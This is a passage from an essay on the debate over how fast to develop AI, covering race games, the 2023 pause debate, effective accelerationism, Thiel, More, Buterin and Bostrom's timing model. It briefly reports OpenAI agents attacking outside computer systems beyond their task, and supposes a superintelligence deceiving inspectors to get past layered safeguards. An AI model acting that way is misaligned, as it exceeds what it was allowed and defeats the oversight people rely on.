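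Amodei used the rival argument mainly to call for slowing China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI or slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He proposed denying those countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which might delay them by a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He admitted that taking such care was in tension with the need to stay ahead.

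Under the rule, chip controls lower g and so reduce the pressure on the leader to launch. They are not a reason to speed up AI. Amodei's version is therefore easier to reconcile with caution than a plan to win by developing AI faster, provided that the leading companies use the time for safety. Competition among them makes that doubtful. Amodei hoped that shared laws and industry standards would restrain this competition, but he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures.

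### Whether it is a race at all

In 2022, Grace had questioned whether AI development should be seen as a race. She began with a game in which building weapons costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. She then changed the game so that if anybody builds, everyone loses ten units. Nobody then gains by building, even if the other side does. The table gives one player's average result in an intermediate game, where any building brings a 50% chance of disaster.

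| | The other side builds | The other side refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Here each player does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, both will keep refraining, so persuading the other side is very valuable. With Grace's payoffs, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, a player gains by building even if the other refrains, and above 90% neither should build.

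Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. The most doubtful assumption is that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 8%. The 90% limit does not change, because once the other side has built, the disaster may happen anyway. The severity of extinction therefore matters a lot to anyone who might start a race, but hardly at all to someone who is certain that the other side will never stop.

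In a more detailed model, Grace let each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and half the safety work also helped the opponent. She set the chance of doom from unaligned AI at only 7% and assumed that the opponent spent nothing on safety. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a better chance of winning. This result depends on the opponent using the safety research, and Grace's friends doubted that the opponent would.

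She also disputed the belief that nobody can slow a valuable technology. Americans had held back nuclear power, and many countries had restricted human cloning without a central agreement. The American drug regulator had blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. These cases show that people sometimes hold back a technology despite its economic value. But none of these technologies offered a decisive military advantage, so the cases are weaker evidence about superintelligence than about ordinary AI products.

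### The pause debate of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. It proposed using the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts could check. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it.

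That September the EA Forum held a debate on the idea. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, opposed it in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on advanced systems, and that they had made little progress before such systems existed. She also argued that a pause would build up an overhang, turning the slow takeoff she expected into a fast one. In her view, research would move to countries outside the agreement, and a global ban would need intrusive surveillance and threats of force.

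Quintin Pope, another researcher, worried mostly about the concentration of power. In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, he argued that existing methods of controlling AI worked fairly well, that the expense of building AI already favoured a few large organisations, and that restrictions could concentrate power further. If he was right about control, a pause would do little for safety and might make a dictatorship more likely.

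Belrose's point about feedback is a good reason to study advanced systems, but it does not show that researchers need a new one every few months. They had barely begun to study the old ones, as Alexander had complained in March. Belrose's point is also more about when to pause than whether to. If a year of research on weak systems cuts the danger by half a percentage point and a year on nearly superhuman ones cuts it by five, people who can pause for only one year should wait until systems are nearly superhuman. Grace had listed this argument among the plausible ones for speed, and knew of no decisive analysis of it either way.

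Saving the delay for later works only if people can still stop development then. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow it deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create them. An early pause might have produced some of those tools, even if it taught researchers little about alignment.

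Alexander surveyed the debate in *Pause For Thought* in October 2023. He distinguished a simple pause of several months from a "surgical" pause, timed to do the most good, and from one that lasts until regulators are ready. Others wanted a total stop or no pause at all. The surgical version matches Aschenbrenner's later idea of spending a lead, since its supporters did not want to use up America's advantage too early.

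He also brought back the old argument about other dangers. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that people would be dead or their societies in steep decline within a century. He feared engineered germs most, followed by stagnation, falling birth rates and tyranny. He thought short, well-chosen pauses could make AI much safer with little loss, so he did not conclude that it should come as fast as possible.

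Alexander's figures support his position. A 50% chance over a century is about 0.7% a year if it is spread evenly, so a six-month pause is worthwhile if it lowers AI's danger by roughly 0.3 percentage points. But even if waiting eventually made AI perfectly safe, a delay of more than about 32 years would leave humanity worse off than launching at once. The limit may be longer, since Alexander expected most of these problems to take generations to become critical, and a society in decline might recover. Still, his view of the future makes the very long halt MIRI wanted much harder to defend than the six-month pause the letter requested.

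### Pacing the frontier

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about alignment from the available models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now considered the models a rich source of insight, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI was playing a growing role in its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task.

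His plan was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, then coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and seek as much agreement with China as possible. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call within a day. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dissented. OpenAI had once preferred short timelines, but in *Built for broad benefit* it supported an international organisation able to slow frontier development when needed, while keeping its goal of building an automated AI researcher.

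In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic's strategy was to set an example that competitors would have to follow, not to rush to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. He accepted that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

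Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept going at the same speed, a six-week delay used 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

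The delay to dangerous AI is much smaller, because Anthropic had postponed one training run but not its research. In December, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model used for the estimate slightly understated the effect. At that rate, gaining a year would take about 150 such postponements. The estimate covers only the time gained, but better security could also keep a rival from stealing Anthropic's AI model and so protect the lead that Amodei's strategy depends on.

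Waiting periods would do more to slow AI development. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic began with an experimental 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found with the AI Futures Project's model that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would produce a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei wanted, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

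Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei both believe that China must not win, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which is more than any American lead could provide.

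### The six premises in the laboratories' case

| Premise | Overhang argument | Rival argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Other dangers are large and lasting | Replaced by the danger of a later, more sudden AI | Replaced by the danger of a rival's AI |
| 2. AI would end or cut them | Early systems give people practice | The leader's AI could restrain rivals |
| 3. Humanity must face AI's danger | Yes | Yes |
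| 4. Waiting helps too little | Waiting makes the arrival more abrupt | Yes, beyond what a lead allows |
| 5. Effort can bring AI forward | Yes | Yes, and can hold rivals back |
| 6. The aim | Survival and shared benefits | Survival and political freedom |

Premise 2 has changed the most. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted a superintelligence that would itself end other threats. An early chatbot doesn't do that. It may help people prepare for superintelligence, but they still have to face it. The rival argument is closer to the old premise, since Aschenbrenner wanted the winner to impose safety rules on everyone else. That would require so much control over other countries that they might go to war to prevent it.

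The laboratories' case also depends more on premise 3 than earlier arguments did. Altman in his email and Amodei in his January essay both argue that because somebody will build AI, a more careful group should build it first. If anyone could enforce a lasting halt, both arguments would lose their reason for haste, whereas Yudkowsky in 1999 would still have had nanotechnology to fear.

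## Effective accelerationism and its critics, 2022–2026

The laboratories argued that careful people should build AI before careless ones did. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dropped that distinction. Its founders wanted everyone to develop AI as fast as possible and trusted competition to find the good uses. The movement began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos. *Tech Strikes Back*, in *The New Atlantis*, reports that he described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the user as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who runs Extropic, an AI hardware company.

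The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the research on AI safety. The investor Joe Lonsdale writes that Verdon started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements". Verdon wanted faster AI development partly because he objected to the people who feared AI, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted it in 1999 because he feared nanotechnology.

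### Growth as a law of nature

The main early statement of the philosophy is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon's newsletter published in 2022. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and give off heat, which raises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of their surroundings. According to the essay, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at this. The essay treats evolution as a special case of this principle and intelligence as a faster version, because intelligence lets living things find new resources. It describes capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

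The exponential comes from a result in physics called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form,

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is a constant of nature. A process that produces 3k of entropy is about 20 times as likely as its exact reverse. For anything large enough to see, the ratio is astronomically high, which is why smoke never turns back into wood.

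But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, while the e/acc argument requires comparing different futures. The theorem does not show that a civilisation is more likely to spread across the galaxy than to destroy itself. England did suggest that matter driven by an outside source of energy will often rearrange itself to absorb more, but this is a hypothesis about certain physical systems. A general tendency to use up energy would not favour survival either, since a burning forest releases its energy much faster than a growing one.

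The essay's other scientific support is Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology that links how fast a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness, or how widely its members' fitness differs. If half of a population grows by 1% a year and half by 3%, the average growth rate at first rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, as the faster half becomes a larger share of the population. If the two rates are 0% and 4%, it rises four times as fast. E/acc's founders conclude that society should tolerate wide variation and leave markets to select what works. They add that regulators cannot steer such a complicated system with poor information and models simple enough for people to understand.

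This is a reasonable case for letting many companies try different things, provided that each failure is local. A company can go bankrupt without destroying its competitors, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone. If 100 independent projects each had a 1% chance of doing so, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them all. People who understand complex systems too poorly to predict the effects of regulation also can't predict the effects of acceleration, so their ignorance counts against both sides.

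### From "is" to "ought"

E/acc's founders wrote that they wanted to follow the "will of the universe". Even if physics did favour growing civilisations, that would not mean anybody should help them grow. In the 18th century, the philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap between what is and what ought to be. One reader of the *Notes* illustrated it with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will help younger organisms grow. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that does not justify letting her die.

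It is also unclear why a future that physics makes likely would need supporters. The founders could answer that it is likely but not certain, and that people can change the odds. In that case AI safety researchers can change them too, and no one can use thermodynamics to determine which changes are good.

Adding a value can repair the argument. The essay supplies one when it calls life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and says that maintaining them requires spreading beyond the solar system and no longer depending on biology. Yudkowsky had a similar aim in 2000, the survival of intelligence. Someone with this aim still needs evidence that speeding up AI makes intelligence more likely to last, and the essay doesn't estimate the background hazard or the danger from AI. It is also vague about the dangers AI is supposed to end, which it describes as a civilisation stuck on one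 planet and a "static equilibrium" that would eventually fail.

The founders partly accept the danger AI poses to humans, because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A conscious machine civilisation that replaced people could count as a success. They consider that the machines might be intelligent but not conscious, and reply that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious minds. This reply depends on their guess that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold. If consciousness uses energy without improving performance, competition would remove it.

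The idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence comes from Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and the essay credits him. Land called for accelerating technology and capital beyond the human, a position Ecstatic Integration calls a nihilist version of Californian transhumanism. E/acc is much more cheerful. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, wrote in a post that "technological optimism" was at its core and that its supporters wanted as much human abundance as possible. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a writer from the older accelerationist scene, quotes the post and dismisses the movement as "a centrist accelerationism". Tan's goal of human abundance is hard to reconcile with Verdon's indifference to whether intelligence stays human.

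### Andreessen on the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took up the cause in two essays that put people first. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm published in June 2023, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution has given animals a drive to survive, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complained that people who feared AI had no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would know that danger was near.

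The complaint about testing was fair to some of the arguments of the time. The point about life does not address the worry, because a chess program can pursue a win without being alive, and an AI could have a use for people's atoms without being alive either. By 2026 there was also some evidence that AI systems could do harmful things their owners did not want. That July, OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems.

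Andreessen accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse AI. He thought a ban could work only if a world government monitored every computer. Instead he wanted the police to enforce existing laws, and governments to use AI in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. His plan is Kurzweil's chain of defences without the last one, a defence against AI itself, which Andreessen thought unnecessary. It also depends on defenders keeping up with attackers who have AI too. He named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk and wanted the West to develop AI as fast as it could.

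That October, Andreessen (2023) argued more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that stagnation leads to internal fighting, collapse and finally death. He held that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He listed "existential risk" among the names for what he described as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. He also wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

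Delaying AI would probably lead to more deaths, and it is right to count them. Andreessen mentions car crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 1.2 million more deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by just 0.015 percentage points would save as many lives on average. If AI could also cure diseases, the reduction in risk would have to be larger to make up for the delay. Andreessen's conclusion depends much less on the number of cures than on his belief that the chance of extinction is zero. If he is wrong about that, his accusation of murder could also apply to people who speed up AI.

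He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of new technologies keep only about 2% of the value they produce. This suggests that markets reward invention too little. A company that risks a worldwide catastrophe would likewise bear only a tiny part of the harm. Markets may therefore produce too little useful technology and too much dangerous technology.

### Thiel on stagnation and world government

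Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, came to see the remedies for existential risk as dangerous in themselves. He had argued for more than a decade that progress outside computing had nearly stopped. In a June 2025 interview, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that modern institutions are "predicated on growth" (quoted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, 2025). He saw AI as almost the only technology that might restore growth. Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, has called the idea of widespread scientific stagnation "nonsense".

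Thiel puts the rest of his argument in religious terms. In an earlier interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as someone who seeks world domination through a single state. He told Douthat that such a person would take power by talking about "existential risk nonstop", a phrase that The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* also highlights. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco, and he later published two essays with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the second essay portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses the dangers of AI, nuclear war and climate change to justify worldwide controls. Thiel describes AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires".

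Without the theology, Thiel's argument is serious. He does not deny that new technologies could cause a catastrophe, but he thinks people underrate the danger of the government they would create to prevent one. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a misguided world government that stops technological progress, although Thiel counts Bostrom among the legionnaires too. Bostrom answered that he understood Thiel's frustration.

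How much this should count against a treaty depends on how likely the treaty is to lead to a permanent tyranny, which Thiel does not estimate. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that a ten-year treaty would cut this to 8%, and that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Leaving other dangers aside, the treaty is worthwhile unless its chance of turning into one is more than about 13%. That chance would be high for an agreement about large data centres, though perhaps not for one that required inspectors to watch every computer.

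Douthat also suggested that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel cofounded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data analysis to governments. If advanced AI makes a world tyranny easier to run, speeding up AI is a doubtful way to prevent one. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That resemblance is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but does not refute it. Lichtenberg's better objection is that someone who regards regulators as servants of the Antichrist has no way to discuss whether a particular rule is good.

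### Shared people and mere resemblance

Like the Extropians, e/acc was libertarian, optimistic and mostly online. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s, wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". The resemblance is weak evidence that e/acc descended from the Extropians, because people who like technology and dislike regulation could easily develop the same outlook independently.

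At least one person, Perry Metzger, directly links the Extropians to effective accelerationism. Max More confirmed in a May 2001 message that Metzger had started the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute's history dates to 1991. CryptoCoinsNews describes him as an uncompromising Extropian and a specialist in computer security. More than thirty years after starting the list, he became chairman of Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group that began work in Washington in 2024. According to the group's *About Us* page, Verdon is on its board.

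The link does not show that e/acc took its argument from the list. More also wrote in his message that Metzger had stopped posting and had not dropped by for some time. In its founding manifesto, the Alliance for the Future bases its case on stagnation and national security rather than on any race against nanotechnology. It also quotes Thiel's warning against the notion that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", which is awkward for a group whose board includes a founder of e/acc.

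The texts mostly cite other influences. The *Notes* cite England, Fisher and Land, and mention transhumanism only to reject its attachment to humans. Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints", including Land, Beff Jezos and Ray Kurzweil, but not More. Kurzweil connects the manifesto to the older debate, because Andreessen takes from him the law that technological progress speeds itself up. Unlike Kurzweil, Andreessen thinks people must deliberately push technology forward to keep this going.

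The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), which they regard as one bundle of related ideologies. Torres discussed the bundle in Mindplex's *TESCREALism* (2023). In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argued that e/acc and effective altruism have nearly the same vision of the future. Torres placed the two an inch apart on an imagined map of ideologies five feet wide, with both three feet from the study of AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

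Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* criticises the thesis and glosses cosmism as "a near-synonym to extropianism", which would mean that two of the seven labels name almost the same thing. Torres and Gebru are right that many of the same people appear in several of these movements, and most of the movements share the hope of a vast future in space. But the bundle is a poor guide to what anyone wants to do about AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both on the Extropians mailing list, and Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide halt. If e/acc descends from that list, AI safety does at least as much, so this shared origin cannot explain why e/acc favours speed.

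Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* offers a simpler explanation, that both e/acc and effective altruism are thin philosophical cover for what Silicon Valley wanted to do anyway. This explanation fits e/acc better, since investors in AI companies gain from a philosophy that opposes restricting those companies. It does not explain why so many effective altruists want to restrict them.

### More's existential opportunity

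More's position differs from Verdon's. In 2023 More published *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, which applied his Proactionary Principle to AI. The futurist David Wood answered in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), and More replied in the comments three days later, so the piece preserves both sides of the exchange.

More had borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. For AI to destroy humanity, it would have to be really intelligent, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, escape control, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives a small number, 0.4% if each is 50%.

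This method works only if a disaster requires every condition and each probability assumes that the earlier conditions are met. For instance, an AI that deceives people and improves itself is much more likely to escape control. With eight conditions at 90% each, the product is 43%, so a modest change in the inputs turns a negligible danger into an enormous one. Some of the conditions also look unnecessary, since several powerful AIs could be as deadly as a single one.

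Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, and that their probabilities add up. Ten independent routes at 0.4% each give a total of almost 4%. More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and had instead presented his own list of obstacles to disaster. He agreed with Wood about the wider range of risks, but still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the specific claim that AI would kill everyone.

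Wood also thought More had offered only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. More denied this with some justification, since his essay listed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He also wanted the makers and users of AI to face legal liability, product recalls and insurance requirements. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought such agencies tend to block innovation or fall under the control of the companies they regulate.

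Liability is a sensible remedy for a faulty medical program. It does less about extinction, because no company could pay for a disaster that left nobody alive to sue, and no insurer could cover it. Wood distinguished "harm", which is local and lets people learn from their errors, from "ruin", which is global and does not. More's case for trial and error is strong when the risk is harm but weak when it is ruin.

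More met Yudkowsky again in an online debate on 9 January 2026, with Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who had also been on the list. According to Mindplex, whose reporter openly sides with the transhumanists, More argued that ageing was already killing everyone and that AGI could help. Billy Brown had expressed this hope in 1999, and it was now More's main reason for wanting AI. Yudkowsky repeated the case he had made with Soares and proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

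Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) places Sandberg between the two because he took the risks seriously but thought several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough. Three independent safeguards that each miss one danger in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But a superintelligence that can deceive its inspectors might get past all three for the same reason, and together they could then miss close to one in ten. The debate therefore depends partly on whether the safeguards would fail separately or together, which people could study without first agreeing about the Singularity.

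The participants also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", an old joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the joke were literally true, the threshold would fall from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years, and the share of people able to destroy the world would rise seventeenfold, from about one in 740 to one in 44. This would make a protective AI more valuable, but it would also increase the danger of making AI widely available. Some participants wanted a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences instead of total control.

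### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already turned that idea into a programme. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does serious harm. But he considered AI different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He proposed d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, which would speed up mainly the technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

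Buterin's d/acc resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds a concern about power. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin preferred defences that protect everyone without an authority deciding who is good. An air filter works against a germ whoever released it, whereas the value of a global surveillance system depends on the people who run it. If defences like the air filter are effective, people can reduce existential risk without a world government, which also answers Thiel's argument.

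D/acc also weakens the original case for hurrying superintelligence, because better defences against other dangers allow more time for alignment research. If the background hazard is 0.5% a year and the danger of launching is 20%, the break-even rule favours waiting a year when that lowers the launch danger by more than 0.4 percentage points. If better defences cut the hazard to 0.1%, the required improvement falls to 0.08 points.

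AI itself is harder to defend against, since air filters and secure software may not stop a superintelligence. Some defensive work also helps attackers, because tools that find software flaws for repair can also find them for exploitation. In January 2025 Buterin accepted that d/acc might not be enough. He suggested legal liability first and then, if the danger became acute, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Verdon has described e/acc as a framework that others can adapt, and Prisco counted d/acc as one such adaptation, but e/acc set out to prevent emergency limits on computing like the one Buterin suggested.

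| | What AI would help to end | View of AI's own danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Notes* on e/acc | Stagnation and confinement to Earth | Accepts that machines may replace humans, denies that unconscious ones would win |
| Andreessen | Stagnation, disease, accidents and attacks | Denies that AI could turn on humanity, accepts misuse |
| Thiel | Stagnation | Accepts it, but fears a world government at least as much |
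| More | Ageing and death | Thinks extinction unlikely, answers other risks with liability |
| Buterin | Attacks, as one tool among many | Accepts it, and would slow AI if necessary |

### From Twitter to campaign money

By 2026 the demand for fewer restrictions on AI had far more money behind it than the e/acc philosophy ever had. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political fund, which had helped unseat a US senator. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. That October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described an offshoot of Leading the Future, Build American AI, that planned to run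 ads for federal rather than state regulation.

*Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (Miller, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had more than $100 million by June 2026. Its new rival, Guardrails Alliance, started with $5 million, mostly from technology workers and trade unions. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs argued for Leading the Future on grounds of economic strength and national security. Those arguments don't rely on claims about thermodynamics or a conscious machine civilisation, and they are easier to present to voters.

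The movement's own institutions look weaker. Alliance for the Future lists its first executive director, Brian Chau, among its alumni and names no successor. In September 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories endorsed Amodei's call to slow frontier development, though OpenAI's president had helped finance the campaign against state regulation a year earlier. Thiel, by contrast, repeated his lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and by July he had reportedly extended his argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to regulating AI.

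## Bostrom's 2026 case from ageing and death

Max More and Marc Andreessen hoped that AI would save people from disease and accidents, but neither weighed those lives against a large chance of extinction. Bostrom did so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from early 2026. The main danger he wants to escape is ordinary death; 170,000 people die each day. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answered that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

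Bostrom compares the options by how long people now alive can expect to live, so his argument no longer requires any threat to the species. He still thinks a friendly superintelligence could help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, but his calculations do not depend on this. In comments on LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, he added that a big nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating on this view even if humanity later recovered.

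### Forty years against 1,400

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, healthy people of about that age have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

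(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

This compares launching at once with never launching, and measures only average lifespan. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. When a critic read the result that way, he replied that it could be "highly misleading" to say the model shows such a risk to be acceptable.

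The limit stays high even if the medical advances are unlikely. If a successful launch has only a 5% chance of raising life expectancy from 40 more years to 1,400, and otherwise changes nothing, the average is 108 years and the limit is still 63%. The limit is more sensitive to how people value the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expectation of 40 more years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The limit then falls to 44%, even if a successful launch is certain to bring the longer lives.

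### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Everyone has a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after it. If research removes the remaining danger at a steady rate r, life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as the danger has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, h/(h + r), but it replaces the background hazard with ordinary mortality, which is much higher. In Binder's example, with a 10% yearly improvement in safety, people wait about 39 years for the danger to fall from 50% to 1%. In Bostrom's model, they launch after 9.4 years, when the danger is still 18.6%.

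The table gives some of the best waiting times for different starting dangers.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% danger | 20% danger | 50% danger | 80% danger | 95% danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

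(The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint in the paper that a LessWrong commenter found by rebuilding the model.) Waits are short when research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and they are often short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The model overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is closer to 8%, because most people are fairly young and face most of their risk decades from now. If the death rate over the next decade is between 0.8% and 1% a year, the same formula gives a wait of roughly nine to eleven years instead of the eight months in the table.

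The change of aim has a still larger effect. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the new model, when the danger is 20%, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months, or about two years with the lower death rate. Premise 6 accounts for nearly all of this difference, because the new model counts only people who already exist, while the earlier calculation counted everyone who might ever live. Bostrom had also planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view, but left that out because the paper was already long.

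### What the refinements change

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows their effect on three cases, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Model | 20% danger, 10% progress | 50% danger, 10% progress | 80% danger, 1% progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
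| Life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the reward lies centuries away, while a failed launch would kill people now. A better life afterwards brings the launch forward, but this effect has a limit. Even if life became ten times as good, a 50% danger with 10% progress would still justify waiting about four years. If the improvement is large enough, discounting brings the launch forward instead, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

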